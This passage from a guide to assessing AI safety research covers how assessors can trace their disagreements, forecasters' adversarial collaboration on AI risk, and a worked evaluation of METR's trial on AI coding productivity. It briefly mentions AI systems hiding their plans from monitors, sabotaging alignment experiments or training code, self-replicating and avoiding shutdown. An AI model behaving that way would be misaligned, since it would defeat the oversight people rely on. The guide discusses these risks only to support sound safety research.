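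The three papers discussed earlier would rank very differently. The monitor for AI agents fits one of the best-supported areas in the 2025 survey. The theorem about world models is closest to agent foundations, which ranks low if progress has to come within two years and higher for someone who values its long-term insights. The 2025 survey did not cover the economist's topic, how quickly AI is taking over AI research, but by the end of 2026 her estimate matched a priority in the Singapore Consensus. Anyone trying to negotiate a slower pace of development would also need an estimate like hers.

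## Finding the source of a disagreement about a paper

People who rank whole fields differently will often disagree about a single paper too, and an overall rating doesn't show why. TERRA's agreement scores, for example, show how often readers disagree about a publication but not the reasons. Two assessors can find the source of their disagreement by writing down the same path to impact and comparing their answers at each step.

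### The same path, 25 times apart

Suppose Leila and Owen both assess the paper on a cheap monitor for AI agents. They have read it closely, trust its results, and use the four steps from the earlier example.

| Step | Leila | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor still works on much more capable systems | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| If so, a leading company adopts it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| It then catches a dangerous system that other checks would have missed | 0.4 | 0.4 |
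| Managers hold that system back | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Whole path | 0.06 | 0.0024 |

Leila's estimate is 25 times Owen's. They can find the source of the gap by swapping one answer at a time. If Owen used Leila's figure for whether the monitor still works, his estimate would rise fivefold, to 0.012. If he also used her figure for the managers, it would rise fivefold again and match hers. Neither figure concerns the paper's quality.

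They should then check that they mean the same thing. For Leila, a monitor that "still works" might catch half of all hidden actions, while Owen might want it to catch nine in ten. If they agree on a meaning and their figures still differ, they can look for evidence. Suppose a trial on next year's models has an 80% chance of giving the right answer, whether or not the monitor will last. A good result would raise Leila's figure from 0.5 to 0.8 and Owen's from 0.1 to about 0.3, so their overall estimates would be 13 times apart instead of 25. A bad result would widen the gap to 37 times, but both would have much less confidence in the monitor. To narrow their disagreement about managers, they would need to know how companies have responded to past warnings.

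People can also agree on a number for different reasons. Suppose Priya gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.02. Her total matches Owen's, but she thinks the monitor may well last and managers will almost never listen. A good trial would triple Owen's estimate but raise hers by only 60%.

Researchers' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe also don't show, on their own, why they disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits this probability into four components and suggests values for them that fit well-known researchers' public estimates, which run from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). It calls its component values rough guesses. Other values could give the same totals, so LeCun's total alone doesn't show which component he doubts.

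### Beliefs that often separate assessors

Leila and Owen disagree about whether findings on current models apply to later ones, and about who will act on research. Both disagreements are common. Several others are about how much good the paper would do if its path to reducing existential risk worked.

One source of disagreement is how likely the danger is. Suppose a successful monitor would remove one two-hundredth of whatever existential risk AI poses. If Leila puts that risk at 20%, success lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. If Owen puts it at 0.12%, success lowers it by only 0.0006 points, and their estimates of the paper's benefit are now more than 4,000 times apart. How soon the danger will come also matters, because the monitor might not be ready in time or might be obsolete by then.

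Assessors may also expect different failures. A monitor that detects an AI's hidden plans doesn't help against a dictator whose AI obeys him, so someone who mainly fears dictatorship could rate the paper low without doubting any of the four steps. Another assessor might know that three other groups are building similar monitors, and so expect this one to make less difference.

People also differ over how much weight to give future generations, but this may not affect the decision. Even on Owen's low figures, the monitor would save about 115 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people alive today, and that could justify a small grant. The weight matters more when he compares papers about different disasters. If only present people count, a disaster that kills 60% of humanity is about 60% as bad as extinction, but if future people count equally, extinction is far worse because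 the survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild.

### When opposing forecasters worked together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes one that ran in April and May 2023. It involved 11 specialists who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters.

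The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how participants argued on a forum and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk.

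The estimates hardly changed. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, not the sceptics' arguments.

Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also differed over how often AI systems would develop goals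 that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Some of the disagreement came from more general habits of thought. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in its 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of nuclear and biological risk. Part of the disagreement may therefore have little to do with AI.

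Track records haven't settled the disagreement either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts were equally accurate overall on the questions resolved by mid-2025.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Since even this answer would close only about 5% of the gap, a reviewer shouldn't dismiss a paper for failing to persuade the other side.

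It makes more sense to ask whose estimate of existential risk the paper could change. The worried group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The theorem about world models would probably do little to change these sceptics' minds, even if its proof is sound. Near-term economic effects didn't seem to be strong cruxes, so a study of AI's effect on jobs is unlikely to settle a disagreement about extinction risk.

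The organisers chose the 22 participants for their opposing views, and found many of the worried ones through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The results therefore don't show how common either view is. Final estimates also varied widely within each group, from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the worried, so knowing which side an assessor is on gives only a rough idea of her estimate.

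People with very different estimates can still reach the same decision. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

### Whether sceptics need to read more

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that operators could always switch off a system that behaved badly. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

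The first view was more common among people who knew less about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence", the usual term for Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with such ideas than from disagreement with them.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. The short passage Field gave respondents to read had no clear effect on their opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics spent far longer on the arguments and barely changed their minds. A sceptical reviewer might learn a lot from a reading list and still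 judge the paper the same way.

Despite their names, the two views also overlap. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

Answers to another of Field's questions may help explain figures like Owen's. Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, though safety researchers were much more likely to agree than academics. Someone who expects AGI to come from different methods has a reason to doubt that today's monitors will work on it. Owen should say whether he doubts only this monitor or all research on current models. If he doubts all of it, he should lower his rating of every paper on current models, including the ones he likes.

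Discussion can help even people who don't change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some said they had learnt when each side's intuition holds. Leila and Owen might also conclude that the monitor will keep working on larger versions of today's models but fail on systems with a different design.

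### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Evidence could help Leila and Owen with both of their disagreements, and this seems true of many arguments about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into premises. They then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, looking for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any others. In the average pair, 40% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

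LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether large numbers of good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable. Koçak and colleagues found four other disagreements between the two men that would disappear if they agreed about the pace of improvement. Anyone comparing two assessments of a paper can look for the source of a disagreement in the same way, by asking which other differences would remain if the assessors agreed on one point.

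Koçak and colleagues expect research and tests to narrow disagreements about causes. They also expect forecasts to change as new evidence accumulates, though some of that evidence will come too late to help a funder. Disagreements over values need negotiation, or an argument framed around what the other person cares about.

The podcast study may understate how much values matter to funders. Guests left more than 40% of their value premises unsaid, so the language models had to infer them. Guests also didn't have to divide a budget, as funders do. Values may determine whether a funder chooses a paper on extinction or one on discrimination by today's AI.

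Assessors can also disagree because they define the danger differently. In the adversarial collaboration, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy or population at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people wouldn't count under that definition, but it would under Greaves's. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI, but otherwise gave probabilities similar to the worried group's. When the institute asked both groups about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, their median estimates were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

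The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no further action. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide, and the organisers acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind. Someone could give 10% in that survey and 0.1% in the adversarial collaboration without contradicting themselves. Assessors should therefore write out their definitions before comparing numbers.

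### Recording a verdict

A note that says "somewhat relevant" is no use to anyone who disagrees with one of the assessor's assumptions. Leila could write this instead:

> This verdict concerns extinction, or permanent loss of human control, caused by an AI system that hides its aims. There is a 50% chance that the monitor still works on much more capable systems. If it does, there is about a 12% chance that it leads a company to hold back a dangerous one. The overall chance of success is therefore about 6%, with a plausible range of 2% to 12%. The estimate depends most on whether the monitor still works. A trial on next year's models has an even chance of going well. If it does, the estimate would rise to about 10%; otherwise it would fall to about 2%.

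Because the 12% is conditional, Owen can substitute his own probability that the monitor still works without redoing the rest. The range comes from letting the probabilities for the monitor and the managers each vary from 0.3 to 0.7. Owen's estimate of 0.24% falls outside it, so a reader can tell that the two disagree and aren't merely unsure. A simple average of their estimates, about 3%, would hide this.

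The last part of the record should also be consistent with the estimate. Before a result comes in, the present estimate must equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried forecaster who starts at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of an answer that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise she would raise it to 29.7%, so the weighted average is 25%. If Leila expected to lower her estimate whatever the trial showed, she should lower it now.

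It helps to write small probabilities both as percentages and as odds. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that in the institute's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds. An institute employee thought the effect on the tournament's forecasters was probably smaller. Another commenter suspected that the examples given with the question mattered more than the format. Until someone tests this on experts, an assessor can at least check that 0.24% and "about 1 in 400" both match what she believes.

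Panel members should write their records before they see each other's. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Following peers is reasonable if they have seen new evidence, but five assessors who copy one another provide little more information than one. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave their ratings and reasons anonymously, read the other responses, and could then revise their own. A panel that does the same and keeps the records from before and after revision can see which arguments changed people's verdicts.

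## One paper assessed from start to finish

In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial of whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. It is an economic study that hardly mentions risk, but METR ran it to help track AI R&D automation. Other researchers have since studied the same question with newer tools, so an assessor can see how well a 2025 assessment of the paper has held up.

### The trial and its result

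For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code. One of them, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

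Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Listing the tasks before the draw prevents a common error. If researchers count lines of code or finished tasks, AI can raise the count by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

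Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(predicted time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and the predicted time adjusts for how hard the task was. Tasks where AI was allowed took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also slightly harder. After the adjustment, β was about 0.17, which means AI made tasks take 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%).

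Almost nobody expected this.

| Whose estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

To find out why, Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add, and the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge. It also struggled with large projects and was often unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The fifth explanation was overconfidence, since people who think a tool is saving them time will keep using it. Developers may also have had reasons besides saving time, as some found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

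### What the authors say it doesn't show

Becker and colleagues list six conclusions that their evidence doesn't support. The evidence doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, because the 16 in the study were unusual. It also doesn't show that AI fails to help people in other kinds of work. It doesn't rule out faster work in the same setting with later models, better ways of using the 2025 models, or much more practice. And it doesn't show that AI slowed all 16 developers, since some were probably faster with it.

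The evidence on whether practice with Cursor helps is especially thin. At first, only one developer seemed to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours, and he was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper went online, a second developer told the researchers he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including him cut the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

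They also warn that people who rely heavily on AI may have declined to take part, because they would have had to give it up for half their tasks.

### Which tests of relevance it passes

The trial clearly qualifies under only one of the four published rules for sorting papers. TERRA would exclude it because it isn't about a catastrophe. ETO would exclude it because it measures how fast people work, not whether AI systems behave safely. The Future of Life Institute could include it only if it were part of a coherent plan to use such measurements to reduce existential risk, and the paper doesn't give one.

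The paper passes the TAI safety database's rule because of METR's motive. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tracking how much AI tools might speed up AI R&D is a top priority for METR, and the trial's method is promising for early warning of AI R&D automation. The abstract doesn't mention any of this, so a compiler who read nothing else could easily reject the paper. Riedel and Deibel would probably have found it anyway, because they wrote to safety organisations to ask for papers. They would probably have left out an identical trial by a university economics department. Steinhardt's complaint about motive applies here too, so an assessor still has to work out what the trial is useful for.

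### From a productivity trial to a lower risk

An early warning would give companies and governments more time to prepare safeguards. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also says that AI systems doing the research could sabotage alignment experiments without anyone noticing.

AI developers already regard the automation of their research as a key capability to monitor, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). The most important users of the trial's results are therefore the people at these companies who decide whether research has sped up enough to need stronger safeguards. They rely partly on what staff tell them. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 for its report on Mythos.

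The trial gives them a reason to discount such answers. Its developers thought that AI made them 1.25 times as fast (1 / 0.80), but it made them 0.84 times as fast (1 / 1.19), so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the Anthropic engineers who reported a fourfold gain overstated theirs by the same factor, their real gain was about 2.7-fold. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, each point of AI capability would then make research about 6% more productive instead of 9%, which is further below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

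But this correction makes the danger look smaller, so it's not obvious how it would reduce the risk. A company that overestimates acceleration will prepare too early, which wastes effort but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It would be worse if a company that knows its surveys overstate acceleration dismissed a high figure when the acceleration was real. A controlled trial would be harder to dismiss. The paper would therefore most plausibly reduce the risk if someone repeated the trial inside an AI company and detected a real acceleration sooner than other evidence would, and the company then strengthened its safeguards before releasing its next model.

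This path has named users and a specific decision that depends on the results. If the 2025 trial had found that tasks took 40% less time, as the outside experts had expected, METR would have had a good reason to warn companies and governments at that point.

Forecasters can also use the trial to interpret benchmarks. When METR gave an AI agent a small set of the trial's tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Forecasters should therefore be slower to assume that an AI system with a high benchmark score can replace a programmer.

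The trial was cheap compared with what is at stake in the decisions it might affect. The 246 tasks took about two hours each and the developers earned $150 an hour, so their pay came to roughly $74,000. The researchers' own time must have added a lot to the cost.

### How it could do harm

The trial contains no hazardous information. Its account of what slowed developers down might help companies improve their coding tools, but these companies already have detailed records of how people use the tools, so the trial probably advances AI capabilities very little, if at all.

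False reassurance is a more serious possibility. The result was surprising and easy to remember, and Reuters, Fortune and other outlets reported it. An official who knew only that AI had slowed programmers down might see no need to plan for automated AI research. Becker and colleagues tried to prevent this by listing conclusions people shouldn't draw.

People have also exaggerated in the other direction. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) describes posts claiming that METR's next experiment had found an 18% productivity boost, when METR had said its data were too unreliable to show the size of the effect. Claims like this could encourage companies to race, but companies already hear so many optimistic figures that one more would make little difference.

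### What the limitations do to the conclusion

The trial supports some claims about AI R&D automation much better than others.

| Claim | How it fares | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI slowed these developers in early 2025 | Survives, but the size is uncertain | The researchers assigned AI at random, but only 16 people took part |
| These developers overestimated how much AI helped them | Survives | Even if AI slowed them by only 2%, their estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable |
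| Staff at AI companies overestimate it too | Weakens | They have different work, newer tools and more practice |
| AI wasn't speeding up AI research in early 2025 | Fails | The trial included no AI research |
| AI won't automate AI research soon | Fails | One measurement can't show a trend |

The first claim stands up to several checks. For example, timing the work from screen recordings instead of the developers' own reports gave almost the same slowdown. But the developers knew whether they were using AI, and a few said being in an experiment had led them to use it too much.

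AI probably looks less useful in this trial than it would be in an AI company, because researchers there write a lot of experimental code that they may soon throw away, while the trial's developers were adding to old projects with very high standards. But programming is only part of AI research, so faster coding may speed up the research as a whole much less.

The trial should therefore have had little effect on anyone's forecast of automated AI research. Suppose that in July 2025 someone gave a 30% chance that AI would double the pace of AI research by the end of 2026. Suppose she also thought the trial had a 40% chance of showing a slowdown if that doubling was going to happen, and a 50% chance if it wasn't. Her estimate should then have fallen only to about 26%. By the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so a reader who had used the trial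 to rule out rapid acceleration would have made a serious mistake.

### Why METR's second experiment broke down

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on over 800 tasks in 143 projects, some newer and smaller than those in the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Tasks took the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

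METR believes these figures probably understate the benefit of AI, because many people no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to join the experiment, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of it because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty hours without it.

Leaving out tasks like these can hide most of the effect. For example, if AI saves 5% of the time on seven tasks out of ten and 80% on the other three, and all ten would take equally long without it, the average saving is about 28%. If developers leave out those three tasks, the measured saving will be only 5%.

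METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the problem worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speedup of about 20%. It deliberately used assumptions that favour a large effect, so the estimate is mainly useful for showing how much selection could matter.

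Based largely on conversations with participants, METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The experiment's data are only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### Two larger studies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by pull requests (sets of code changes that a developer submits for review).

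Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

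The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial would provide. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate gains that build up with practice. They also checked whether people had gamed the target. Pull requests got larger, not smaller, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

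The increase was 44% in newer code repositories but only about 12% in those created before 2022, where it could easily have been due to chance. This fits METR's first result, which came from old and complicated projects.

The study's findings on code review may matter more for existential risk than its estimate of output. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, but that measure would miss subtle, unnoticed flaws. If the same thing happened at an AI company, people would check less of the code that trains and tests new models, which would make it easier for a model to sabotage that code.

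For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. They matched each person who started using an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (versions of software that people can install). More new apps appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps didn't grow.

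Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weight on each, is:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is AI's contribution and H is human work, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by only 21%, and even an unlimited amount of A would raise it by 26%. Gains in AI research could be limited in the same way if people still have to choose the experiments and check the results. That limit would no longer hold once AI could do those jobs too, so this model can't show that acceleration will remain modest.

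Demirer and colleagues' data don't cover software that companies build for their own use, which includes most of the code that AI companies use for research. Like He and colleagues' study, theirs provides very little evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research.

### What has aged and what may last

The 19% slowdown is out of date. The later studies measured different things, so they don't contradict it, but they make it very unlikely that AI still slows most developers. Anyone who cites the figure should give the study's date and the kind of project it covered.

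The gap between how fast people think they work and how fast they actually work may last longer, though the evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, someone might use AI to build an impressive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart might not help the project much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. But METR couldn't check the survey answers against people's actual output. As far as METR knows, the 2025 trial is the only study that has measured both perceived and actual gains in the same people, and it had only 16 participants.

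Fixing the tasks in advance and recording what people expect are still good ideas, but withholding AI works badly once people depend on it. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. An AI company could also randomly give its staff either its newest model or last year's. Staff would probably object less to this than to having no AI, and the company would learn how much each new model adds.

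### Two verdicts

The paper is already published, so its priority now depends on whether a funder should pay for more work like it. Suppose two assessors are considering a trial of this last kind at a leading AI company. They agree on everything described so far, including that the original estimate is out of date. Each gives the trial a 50% chance of producing a usable result. If the result changed the company's view of how much AI was speeding up its research, each thinks there would be a 30% chance of better safeguards arriving in time. They disagree only about how likely a usable result is to change that view. The first assessor writes:

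> This paper is high priority for the risk that humans lose control after AI research speeds up faster than a company realises. A usable result would have a 50% chance of changing the company's view, so the whole path has about a 7.5% chance of working. This assumes that managers will explain away signs of acceleration until a controlled trial confirms them. The rating should fall if companies strengthen their safeguards promptly without such a trial.

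The second writes:

> This paper is a low priority for addressing the same danger. A usable result would have only a 5% chance of changing the company's view, so the whole path has about a 0.75% chance of working. The 5% estimate assumes that companies will judge acceleration by how quickly their models improve, which they can measure without knowing how much faster their staff work. In November 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on its overall rate of progress. The rating should rise if a company delays safeguards because it can't tell whether AI is causing its faster progress.
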